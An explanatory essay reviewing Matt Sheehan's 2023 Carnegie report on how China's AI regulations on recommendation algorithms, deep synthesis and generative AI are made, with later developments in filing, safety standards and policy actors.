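# Matt Sheehan's 2023 Carnegie report "China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made"

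## What the report is and what it argues

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* is a working paper by Matt Sheehan, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published on 10 July 2023. It examines Chinese rules that were among the world's first binding national regulations on artificial intelligence. In 2021, regulators finished rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide which posts, videos or products a user sees. In 2022, they finished rules on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio and video that AI makes or alters. In April 2023, they released draft rules on generative AI services such as chatbots. Sheehan argues that these rules place real constraints on companies and deserve study outside China. He also argues that they come out of a policy process involving scholars, journalists, firms and competing ministries, rather than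 from detailed orders by President Xi Jinping.

The report analyses only the draft of the generative AI rules. The final version, the Interim Measures, came out later in July 2023, and a note since added to the report describes the final version as "significantly less restrictive".

Sheehan lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a journalist, and later led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Matt Sheehan*. He turned to regulation in 2021. In an April 2026 podcast interview, Differentiated Understanding's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, he described the move as a bet that China's domestic rules would matter far beyond its borders if the country stayed at or near the frontier of AI.

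### A planned series of three

Sheehan announced the report as the first of three papers, and The Wire China's *Matt Sheehan on How China Is Shaping Its AI World* (2023) introduced it the same way that August. He originally planned an overview, then a paper centred on the recommendation algorithm rules, then one on deep synthesis and generative AI. Instead, the second paper, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), published on 27 February, covered both the recommendation and the deep synthesis rules and left generative AI to a "third and final paper". The Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development also published an essay by Sheehan adapted from the 2023 report, under the same title.

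That third paper does not seem to have appeared. In December 2026, the project page for the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* featured the 2024 follow-up but no sequel to it, and Sheehan lists no sequel in *About Matt* on his own website. Both pages show only selected works, so a third paper could exist without being listed.

Sheehan wrote the 2023 report while Chinese scholars and companies were still arguing over the draft generative AI regulation, and he left a full account of that argument to a later paper that apparently never appeared. The closest substitute is *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), which he wrote with his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer. They do not present it as part of the series, and it covers the dispute in only a few paragraphs of a history that runs from 2017 to 2025, which leaves a gap where the 2023 report was least finished.

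### Party, state and kinds of rule

Two hierarchies govern China, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the state, and they overlap so much that specialists often speak of a single "party-state". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which drafted all three sets of rules, belongs to both. In the 2024 follow-up, Sheehan calls it "one organization with two nameplates", a party body that also has an identity within the government. The CAC dates from 2014, and its main job is regulating online content, though it has since expanded into cybersecurity and data.

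Several other bodies have a stake in AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) promotes research, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of technology. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition law. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the powerful, well-funded economic planning body. It has no role in the 2023 report because China's leaders only made it a coordinator of AI policy around the time the report came out or somewhat later. Above the ministries sit the State Council, roughly a cabinet, and the National People's Congress, the legislature.

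Some of the documents these bodies issue only give guidance. In December 2020, for example, the party's Central Committee published a five-year outline for legal reform that named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the problems needing attention. Expert committees connected to MOST have also issued ethical principles for AI. Ministry regulations go further and place duties on companies. All three sets of rules in the report are ministry regulations, although the generative AI text was still a draft.

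A law passed by the National People's Congress ranks above ministry regulations, which must comply with it, and can cover far more. Sheehan points to internet regulation as a precedent. Through the 2000s and early 2010s, ministries issued a series of narrow regulations, which the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 then drew on and broadened. He expected AI regulation to follow the same route and lead to a national AI law.

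### Two ways of not reading the rules

Sheehan objects to two habits in foreign commentary. One is to dismiss the rules as meaningless, on the grounds that Xi and the CCP can disregard their own regulations whenever they like. The other is to use the rules as a political prop. When Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, announced plans to regulate AI in 2023, he called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a geopolitical adversary "write the rules of the road". Sheehan grants that both attitudes start from something true, but says that people who hold them tend not to look at what the regulations require.

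Sceptics who dismiss China's AI rules confuse the question of whether the rules restrain the party with whether they restrain companies. Sheehan largely agrees with the sceptics about the party. He writes in the 2024 follow-up that the regulations give citizens "meaningful protection" from Chinese companies but not the same protection from the party-state. The evidence mostly supports his view that the rules restrain companies. Singer and Sheehan report that platforms added features for switching off algorithmic recommendations, as the 2021 rules required. They also acknowledge that many provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

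Some critics of the rules also assume that companies can't safely ignore them. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains*, for example, argues that content controls could impair the performance of Chinese models and that the responsibilities placed on providers could overburden them. Yet Sheehan told Differentiated Understanding in 2026 that much of his job is still explaining that China seriously regulates AI at all.

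Sheehan also thinks the regulations matter outside China. He expects Chinese rules to become the default settings of exported products, so they could affect how a language model used in Indonesia filters content, or which safety features a self-driving car has in Europe. He expects them to influence research, since China produces more AI research than any other country and its companies will look for techniques that satisfy regulators. He also expects American and Chinese systems to meet more often in financial markets and international airspace, where each side needs to know what constrains the other's systems. These are all forecasts, and the report does not document a case in which a Chinese AI rule has already changed a product abroad, so this part of the argument is plausible but untested.

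Sheehan also argues that governments can learn from the structure of another country's regulation even if they reject its content. They can study what companies must disclose, how officials audit a model, and which technical standards turn out to be workable. A disclosure requirement that serves censorship in one country can serve democratic oversight in another.

The 2024 follow-up describes a case in which China may have borrowed from New York City. While the CAC was consulting experts on the recommendation algorithm rules, one of them pointed to the city's directory of algorithms used by its agencies. China later created a registry with similar public entries, though Sheehan treats New York only as a possible inspiration. The two serve different purposes, since New York's directory helps citizens watch their government, whereas China's registry covers private companies and gives the state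 more information than it gives the public. How well the registry works in China may depend on powers over companies that democratic regulators lack, so a democratic government that copied it might not get the same results.

### Reverse engineering

Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. He breaks a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, and traces each back through the stages of policymaking, which he pictures as a four-layered "policy funnel". He aims both to explain existing rules and to anticipate new ones. If an idea in a current regulation first appeared years ago in a state newspaper or a think tank report, today's newspapers and reports may contain early signs of the next regulation.

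For example, Sheehan searched Chinese state media for the phrase "algorithmic recommendation", which appears in the title of the 2021 rules. He traced its emergence to a party backlash in 2017 against news apps in which algorithms, rather than editors, chose what appeared. The apps were made by ByteDance, which also created TikTok. (The 2024 follow-up adds that scattered mentions go back to 2014 and that criticism began to build in late 2016.) He infers from this history that the original motive for the rules was the party's fear of losing its ability to set the public agenda. Protections for workers and consumers came later, as other people joined the discussion.

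Tracing a phrase to an earlier use shows that the idea was available to the drafters, but not that it influenced them. Sheehan acknowledges this in the 2024 follow-up, where he writes that how the term "deep synthesis" became established in the drafting process "remains a mystery". Interviews can provide firmer evidence, as when advisers who worked on the recommendation algorithm rules told him what had prompted the protections for delivery workers. A search that starts from the final text also tends to miss proposals that regulators considered and dropped. The 2023 report itself does little of this tracing. It gives an overview and some conclusions, and most of the supporting history appeared seven months later.

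Sheehan limits the report to national-level documents that "explicitly and primarily" target AI or algorithms for regulation or governance. This leaves out local rules on matters such as autonomous vehicles, national policies that mainly stimulate the industry, and the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, even though that law affects AI developers. The government's 2017 plan for AI development is mostly industrial policy, but Sheehan lists it among the notable documents because it also sets a timetable for regulation up to 2030.

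### Four goals and their order

From these documents Sheehan infers three main goals and one auxiliary goal. The most important is to make AI serve the CCP's agenda, above all by controlling information to protect political and social stability. The second is to address AI's social, ethical and economic harms. Sheehan thinks outsiders often overlook this goal, and insists that the scholars, journalists and officials involved are "genuinely grappling" with such problems, within tight political limits. The third is to create conditions for China to become the world leader in AI, which the 2017 plan aimed to achieve by 2030. The auxiliary goal is to lead the world in regulating AI. Sheehan calls this a "nice-to-have", a small bonus for Chinese business and soft power that has little influence on the rules.

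Sheehan defends the top and bottom of this ranking but says little about the middle. The report doesn't establish that reducing social harms matters more to Beijing than technological leadership, and it may be safer to treat those two goals as unranked.

Sheehan argues that leading the world in AI regulation was a low priority for China, and his main evidence is what China chose to regulate first. Recommendation algorithms are everywhere, but they are not a major theme of the international debate on AI governance. A government that wanted to be seen leading that debate would have started elsewhere. The 2021 rules do not contain the term "artificial intelligence", and hardly anyone outside China uses the term "deep synthesis". Sheehan also cites Chinese policy actors, some of whom saw going first as a disadvantage. They had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but it was moving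 too slowly to help them.

The argument is reasonable, but parts of it are weaker than they first appear. In the 2024 follow-up, Sheehan explains that the recommendation algorithm rules were "as much about internet regulation as AI" and took many components from older rules on online content. That explains the missing term, so its omission is weak evidence of what officials want when they regulate AI as such.

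The point about "deep synthesis" concerns a label. The underlying worry was deepfakes, which were a prominent topic abroad. According to the same follow-up, almost every early article about them in Chinese state media cited American research. The testimony of people involved is probably better evidence, since officials who saw being first as a burden were presumably not competing to be first. China's later diplomacy, such as the Global AI Governance Initiative it launched in October 2023, shows interest in international influence, but not that this interest shaped the earlier domestic rules.

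The case for ranking information control first is stronger, because both finished regulations grew out of fears about online content. But the choice of documents affects this result, since all three sets of rules came from the CAC, whose purpose is to control online content. A study that gave equal attention to industrial policy, or to local rules on self-driving cars, might well have found a different order of priorities.

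The order of these priorities may also change over time. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. They place the recommendation algorithm and deep synthesis rules in a period of confidence and crackdown between 2020 and late 2022. ChatGPT and a weak economy then pushed policy toward loosening, until, in their judgment, "economic recovery was more critical than ideological purity". This cycle is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking that always puts information control first. It fits better with what Sheehan told Differentiated Understanding in 2026, that control remained a first priority but the leadership had wanted more balance since 2023.

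Concern about AI's effect on jobs also seems to have grown a great deal since Sheehan drew up his list of goals, without displacing the older concern about information. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, his post from spring 2026, describes an exercise in which about a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists ranked seven risks. In early 2024 they ranked the effect on employment sixth. When he ran a version of the exercise again in early 2026, employment came second, almost level with misinformation, which came first. Sheehan calls these surveys "very unscientific", and the participants advise government and companies rather than decide policy.

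## The three regulations and the tools they share

The CAC issued all three drafts alone, and other ministries co-signed the final versions. The last row of the table includes the Interim Measures, which Sheehan's report does not analyse.

| Rules | CAC draft | Final version | In force | Signatories of the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, SAMR |
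| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 (Interim Measures) | 15 August 2023 | CAC, NDRC, MOST, MIIT, Ministry of Education, Ministry of Public Security, National Radio and Television Administration |

### Recommendation algorithms

The recommendation algorithm rules cover more than recommendation algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide for companies from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, lists five types of algorithm that the rules cover: those that generate content, personalise what users receive, rank and select items, search and filter, or make dispatch decisions. The same regulation therefore applies to short-video feeds, search engines and the systems that send couriers to restaurants.

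Much of the text concerns content. Some of it is exhortation, such as the duty to "uphold mainstream value orientations". A more concrete provision requires platforms to set up ways for staff to manually adjust lists of top searches and hot topics so that they reflect official priorities. Regulators can check compliance with this provision by looking at the lists.

Users gained the right to switch off algorithmic recommendations, delete the tags that a platform uses to personalise their feed, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major impact on their interests. The Han Kun lawyers add that platforms must offer a mode for minors, with limits on content and time, and adapt their services for older people.

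Other provisions bar companies from using algorithms to compete unfairly, to induce addiction or overspending, or to charge customers "unreasonably" different prices because of their preferences or buying habits. Companies whose algorithms schedule workers must protect those workers' rights to pay and rest and improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. The rules leave much of this vague, including how large a price difference must be to count as unreasonable.

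### Deep synthesis

Concern about deepfakes prompted the deep synthesis rules, but the final text covers almost any use of AI to create or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes online. The rules require two layers of labelling, which Sheehan describes in the 2024 follow-up. All generated or edited content must carry a digital watermark that identifies it, and content that might confuse or mislead the public also needs a "conspicuous label".

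Providers must register users under their real names and review both prompts and outputs, either by hand or with software. If a tool edits someone's face or voice, the provider must remind the user to get that person's consent. The rules ban using deep synthesis to produce or spread "fake news", a provision that Sheehan counts among their vague censorship requirements. Tools that edit biometric features, or that produce content touching on national security or the nation's image, need a security assessment. Companies that supply the underlying technology to other providers also have assessment and filing duties.

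### The generative AI draft

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the CAC and its partners signed the deep synthesis rules. The rules formally covered chatbots because they included text generation, but CAC officials soon decided that they were inadequate. The drafters had been thinking about deepfakes. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a type of system that people can use for many purposes. A label can warn viewers that a video is fake, but it does little about the other problems of these models. The rules also applied only to services provided over the internet, which left out generative AI that ran offline.

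The April 2023 draft covered nearly the same technologies but was written with these newer worries in mind. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it for Stanford University's DigiChina project as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Article 4 required generated content to be "true and accurate". Article 7 required providers to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, and did not infringe intellectual property.

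No provider could have guaranteed this in 2023. Developers train language models on text from millions of websites, far more than anyone could check for accuracy or copyright. Much of that text is fiction or opinion, which nobody can certify as true, and removing it would make the data less diverse. Even a model trained on perfect data could produce false statements, because it learns patterns in text and uses them to compose new sentences. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, and Sheehan described them as an unsolved technical problem. Article 5 also made providers responsible, as producers, for whatever their systems generated.

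### From the draft to the Interim Measures

The Interim Measures are dated 10 July 2023, the day Sheehan's report came out. Sun and Zeng's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a comparison of the draft and final texts for the Future of Privacy Forum, gives 10 July as the publication date, but according to Air University, a US Air Force institution, the CAC released them on 13 July. The CAC had approved the final version internally on 23 May, so the draft Sheehan analysed was already out of date when his report appeared.

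The legal texts largely support Carnegie's later note that the final version is "significantly less restrictive". The table compares the draft with a translation of the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" (Article 4) | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability (Article 4) |
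| Quality of training data | Providers ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Article 7) | Providers take effective measures to increase them (Article 7) |
| Intellectual property | Training data may contain no infringing content (Article 7) | Providers must not infringe others' lawful rights when handling training data (Article 7) |
| Exemptions | None stated | Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public (Article 2) |
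| Security assessment and filing | All public services, before launch (Article 6) | Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Article 15) | Stop and remove it, correct the model, and report to regulators; no fixed deadline for retraining (Article 14) |
| Profiling users from their inputs | Banned (Article 11) | No express ban (Article 11) |
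| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension or termination, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 20) | Warnings and suspension, no fines (Article 21) |

The most important change concerns accuracy. The draft put a provider in breach if its chatbot gave a false answer, whereas the Interim Measures only require the provider to take effective steps to make answers more accurate. Sun and Zeng describe this as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. A smaller edit, from prohibiting "false information" to prohibiting "fake and harmful information", also arguably spares harmless mistakes.

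The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. In the English translation, the draft appears to regulate research and development itself, but the Chinese sentence can also mean that it regulates developers only when they serve the public. The Interim Measures made the narrower reading explicit, so a company can build a model for its own staff, or a university can experiment with one, without being covered.

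Some provisions stayed strict or became stricter. Content must still uphold the "Core Socialist Values", and this duty now applies to users of generative AI as well as providers. A new article allows the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. During inspections, providers must explain their training data and algorithms and give "necessary" technical and data support. Sun and Zeng read this as a duty to hand over the data and algorithms themselves, where the draft had asked only for descriptions. The wording does not quite require that, but it is broad enough for inspectors to request them.

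### The algorithm registry

The recommendation algorithm rules also created the algorithm registry, which the later rules reused. The registry grew out of *beian*, an old administrative practice in which people and companies put things such as construction projects and published books on record with the government. China had already extended the practice to websites, and the CAC started a registry for blockchains in 2019.

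The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found dates from 2016. A student had died after undergoing a bogus medical treatment he found through an ad on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, argued that without a registry neither regulators nor the public could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money. Sheehan does not establish whether Liu's proposal influenced the CAC.

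A company has to file if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. The test is loose enough that the first batch of entries included apps that recommended parenting tips. Under the recommendation algorithm and deep synthesis rules, the company must file within ten working days of starting the service.

The recommendation algorithm rules require companies to file only the algorithm's name and type, the form of the service, where they use the algorithm, and a security self-assessment. The form described in the CAC's user manual for the registry is longer. Companies must also state whether their input data include biometric or identity information, and list all the open-source and self-built datasets on which they trained the algorithm. The manual does not explain what the self-assessment should contain, but Sheehan thinks it probably follows a 2018 CAC document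 on security assessments for internet services.

The CAC then publishes a short version with a non-technical description of how the algorithm works. In its entry, for example, the delivery company Meituan says its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. The full details stay private because of concerns over trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore see who has filed and for what purpose, but have little way to check a company's description.

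*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares China's algorithm register with the UK's, which covers algorithms in central government. British departments publish much more, including impact assessments, but no regulator has to approve their entries. In China, failure to register can stop a company from launching a service.

### From filing to something close to a licence

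Regulators gained the power to stop a launch largely through practice. Article 17 of the Interim Measures only requires providers to carry out security assessments and file their algorithms under existing rules, but during 2023 regulators began accepting filings only once they were satisfied that a model was safe. By 4 September, about three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" to serve the public.

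Pi and colleagues describe the result as "pre-market approval" and distinguish two tracks. One covers what an algorithm does in a particular service and how it affects users. The other covers a large model itself, including its training data and safety measures. The city of Shenzhen rewards registration with subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per algorithm.

A technical standard turned the informal talks between regulators and companies into tests. In the 2024 follow-up, Sheehan described an October 2023 draft that required each training dataset to contain less than 4 percent objectionable material and over 90 percent of answers to sensitive prompts to be acceptable. The draft's text differs slightly on the first point. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, applied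 the 4 percent limit to a manual sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole body of training data. It set a 5 percent limit for each source, and companies had to blacklist any source above that.

The draft also included a test for excessive caution. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second set had to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company could not pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

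The standard now in force is GB/T 45654-2025, which two national standards bodies issued on 25 April 2025 and which took effect on 1 November that year. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the final text, shows that the main numbers survived:

- Providers may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".
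- At least 96 percent of training data must pass a manual check, and at least 98 percent must pass an automated one.
- At least 90 percent of a model's outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to age discrimination and infringing copyright.
- The 95 and 5 percent limits on refusals remain.

The legal weight of these numbers has changed a little. The 5 percent source limit and the 90 percent output rate are in the main text, but the checks on training data and refusals are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The "T" in the standard's number means it is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so a company that wants the CAC's acceptance has good reason to meet it. CSET doubts how far regulators can enforce the stricter provisions when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models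 so quickly.

The number of products that have passed through this system has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November, reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing by 31 October. Local offices had also used a simpler procedure to register 955 applications that draw on models already on file. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These figures do not include refusals, withdrawals or waiting times, so they cannot show how demanding the process is or how many products it has kept off the market.

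### How the rules are built

Governments can regulate AI through training data, computing power, algorithms or the behaviour of the finished product. Sheehan found that China had focused unusually heavily on algorithms. Companies must disclose each algorithm separately in the registry, and some had to make more than five filings for a single app, covering functions such as personalised recommendation and content filtering. He infers that Chinese regulators think they need to understand individual algorithms, and perhaps intervene in them.

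Sheehan acknowledged that the rules also dealt with training data and results, and generative AI has since increased the focus on both. The pass marks in the current standard apply to training data and a model's answers, not to how its algorithms work. His finding fits the rules of 2021 and 2022 better than the system that followed.

Sheehan also argued that China was building tools and expertise it could reuse. The evidence for reusable tools is strong. The Interim Measures adopt the registry by referring to the recommendation algorithm rules and the labelling duty by referring to the deep synthesis rules, so regulators did not have to design either one from scratch.

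It is harder to tell how much officials have learned. They knew little at first. When CAC staff met ByteDance to discuss its filings, the Wall Street Journal reported, they "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the company's representatives resorted to metaphors. Sheehan considered such meetings awkward but probably necessary. The later standard is far more sophisticated, but Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, so some of the expertise belongs to the companies being regulated.

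Sheehan also finds that Chinese rulemaking is vertical and iterative. Each regulation covers a group of related applications, and when one proves inadequate, regulators issue another. For example, in November 2019 the CAC and two other bodies required labels on "false audiovisual information" made with deep learning, but the scope of the rules was unclear. The deep synthesis rules then defined the technologies and the types of label more fully, and a technical standard added detail in 2023. This approach lets officials respond quickly, but companies have to work out how several overlapping rules apply to the same product. Sheehan reports that regulators see this confusion as an acceptable tradeoff.

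The European Union chose a horizontal law, the AI Act, which covers AI across many uses and sets duties according to risk. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Act bans some practices and requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. The EU also had to adjust its rules, and a 2026 regulation changed the timetable for several of the high-risk duties. But companies in the EU had a single framework they could read in advance, whereas Chinese companies had to follow a series of separate regulations as they appeared.

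## How a regulation gets made: the four layers and the actors

Sheehan's model of Chinese rulemaking, the policy funnel, has four layers: real-world events; the outlook of Xi Jinping and the party; the "world of ideas," where scholars, journalists and companies debate what to do; and the bureaucracies that write the rules. Sheehan warns that proposals "pinball" back and forth between the layers rather than moving through them in a fixed order, and that the importance of each layer depends on the issue. He thought most of the work on AI rules up to mid-2023 had taken place in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies.

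### The four layers

A regulation usually starts when a change in the world, such as a new technology or business model, creates a problem for officials. Economic and political conditions limit how they can respond. ChatGPT prompted the generative AI draft, for example, but China's position in AI and its growth prospects affected how much harm from strict rules officials were willing to accept.

In the second layer, the party's worldview determines whether a change counts as a problem, and what kind of problem it is. The 2024 follow-up gives the example of Toutiao, ByteDance's popular news app, which became a political problem. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. Later that month the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that an era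 of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms three days in a row.

In the third layer, think tank researchers, AI scientists, investigative journalists, corporate lobbyists and others turn a general wish to act into specific remedies. They cannot propose anything that contradicts Xi's stated wishes, and they can say very little on a subject such as Taiwan. Sheehan found the debate on AI unusually open, perhaps because the subject was technical and so new that ministries and state-owned companies had not yet developed interests to defend. In the fourth layer, party and state bodies choose among the proposals, bargain over them and write the binding text.

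Toutiao's case shows how an issue can move back and forth between the layers. After the press campaign, regulators went straight to punishment, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. It didn't ask technical experts to study recommendation algorithms until 2019. The party's Central Committee put the subject on its legal agenda in December 2020, and the CAC published its draft rules in August 2021. The first rules on deepfakes came much faster. A face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release in August 2019, and the CAC issued its first labelling rules that November. Sheehan thinks they were probably a "slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao.

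This flexibility makes the funnel realistic but hard to test, because almost any history fits if an issue can pass through the layers in any order, any number of times. The funnel is more useful as a checklist of where to look for influences than as a theory of which will matter most. The claim that the lower two layers had most of the influence on the regulations is easier to test, and whether it is true depends largely on what Xi did.

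### What Xi decides

Sheehan thinks that Xi has set the direction of AI policy and left the details to others. In a 2018 speech, for example, Xi said that China must make AI safe, reliable and controllable, but officials and their advisers had to work out what that required. Many foreign observers assume that Xi, having gathered so much power, makes every important policy decision, and Sheehan agrees that he micromanages some issues. Xi gave feedback on plans for a crackdown on private tutoring, cancelled the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group, and tied himself personally to the zero-COVID lockdowns.

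Sheehan offers three pieces of evidence. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but had not done so for the AI regulations. The regulations also lacked the uncompromising approach to difficult trade-offs that Sheehan considers typical of Xi's interventions. Finally, many provisions could be traced to think tanks or academics.

Silence in state media is weak evidence that China's leaders haven't made a decision. Sheehan reports in his 2026 post *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that after ChatGPT's release, the top leadership apparently put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy across ministries but never announced it. If leaders can make such a large decision in private, they can also make smaller ones that way.

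The argument from style is not much stronger. The generative AI draft was uncompromising, demanding a level of accuracy that no company could achieve, yet Sheehan does not attribute it to Xi. The origins of individual provisions are the best evidence of the three because they point to other people who supplied the content, but they cannot show whether Xi or his aides approved it.

Xi can also easily send the CAC private instructions, because it serves as the office of a party commission on cyberspace that he used to chair and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Sheehan still believes that the bodies above the ministries provide direction and approval but are not usually "in the weeds" of regulatory requirements, though he admits that parts of any outsider's account of these internal politics are informed speculation. Xi probably did not design the early AI rules, but nobody outside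 the system can be sure.

Xi's involvement may have grown since then. Singer and Sheehan note in their 2025 Carnegie paper that Xi warned a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

### Advisers and ministries

Sheehan considers the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to MIIT, the most influential think tank. It has technical expertise that the CAC lacks. In early 2019 the CAC asked an AI industry alliance, which CAICT leads in practice, to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the detection of illegal content.

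The committee held workshops with academics and large platforms, and drafted a self-regulation pledge for companies. By 2020, its technical requirements for news recommendation systems had become a certification scheme. The committee also asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to send in recommendations. Companies therefore had a chance to preview and influence the rules about two years before the CAC published its first draft.

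Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance studies how other countries govern algorithms and makes recommendations for China. Sheehan also names four scholars as particularly notable: Liang Zheng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, and Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He promised to explain their contributions in later papers, but the 2024 follow-up does this in detail only for Sun, who studies delivery workers.

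In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), an essay for *China Daily*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan describes Chinese rulemaking as a pattern of quick, targeted responses to concrete problems, which fits the first layer of the funnel. Zhang took part in the process and was writing for a state-run newspaper, so the essay may make the process look tidier than it was.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the central actor in this process. It persuaded the Central Committee to take up recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and it writes the drafts, often with experts from think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) or the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). It then brings in other ministries to sign the final version, which gives them a stake in the rules and makes enforcement easier. It was still issuing rules jointly in April 2026, when,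 according to a University of Cologne blog, it and four other agencies regulated AI services that imitate human companions.

The other ministries bring their own interests. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology contributes technical work, while the Ministry of Public Security handles law enforcement. The Ministry of Science and Technology led early AI policy but did not sign the first two regulations because online content was outside its main field.

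A change to the recommendation algorithm rules is a rare visible sign of bargaining between agencies. The CAC's draft didn't ban using algorithms for unfair competition, but the final version did. SAMR, the competition regulator, co-signed that version during its campaign against the big platforms. Sheehan infers that SAMR asked for the ban, which is likely, although he cites no participant who confirmed it.

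### From first draft to final text

The CAC has more than a dozen bureaus, each with its own specialism and contacts, so the choice of lead bureau affects which experts get a hearing. Sheehan infers the lead bureau from the address to which the public must send comments. By this test, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the first two regulations, and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the generative AI rules. The process varies, but the first two regulations appear to have followed this sequence:

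1. The lead bureau writes a text with help from outside experts.
2. The other CAC bureaus comment on it.
3. Other ministries and agencies comment on it.
4. The CAC publishes a draft and invites comments from the public.
5. Ministries and agencies comment again on a revised version.
6. The CAC issues the final text, often with other ministries as co-signatories.

The CAC may consult more than one hundred experts on a single regulation. Some give general advice, while others write parts of the text. The CAC sometimes sets up a formal drafting group but does not always publish its members' names.

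Outsiders can read only the draft published at the fourth step and the final version from the sixth. The draft has already been through two rounds of internal comment, so comparing the two texts shows only the last part of the bargaining.

### Delivery riders and Article 20

By 2020 about six million people in China delivered restaurant food, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, set delivery times and determined pay. That September the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long investigation that described riders running red lights, and sometimes dying, as they tried to meet the deadlines. The article drew on years of research by Sun Ping and other sociologists.

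The article spread quickly online. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible delivery time, but many commentators dismissed these changes as cosmetic. State media joined the criticism.

In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve their algorithms for assigning orders and setting pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by SAMR and the CAC, told platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC then included protections for workers in its recommendation algorithm rules, as Article 20. No other article in those rules is mainly about labour, which had no clear connection to the CAC's main work.

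This is the best documented of Sheehan's cases. Advisers who helped draft the regulation told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry led to the provisions. He adds that the CAC is especially sensitive to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion.

How the article led to the rule is less certain than where the process started. The State Council acted before the CAC published its draft, so the CAC may have been following the government's lead as well as public opinion. The issue also suited Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality. The 2024 follow-up is inconsistent about when the worker protections were added. In one passage, Article 20 is an addition to the final version, but in another, the August 2021 draft already protected workers. If the second passage is right, the protections were added during the closed stages of drafting, before the public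 could comment.

The party-state was willing to address the riders' grievance but not to let workers organise around it. Journalists and sociologists helped to change a regulation, but police often detained riders who led strikes, and a prominent labour organiser was in custody by early 2021.

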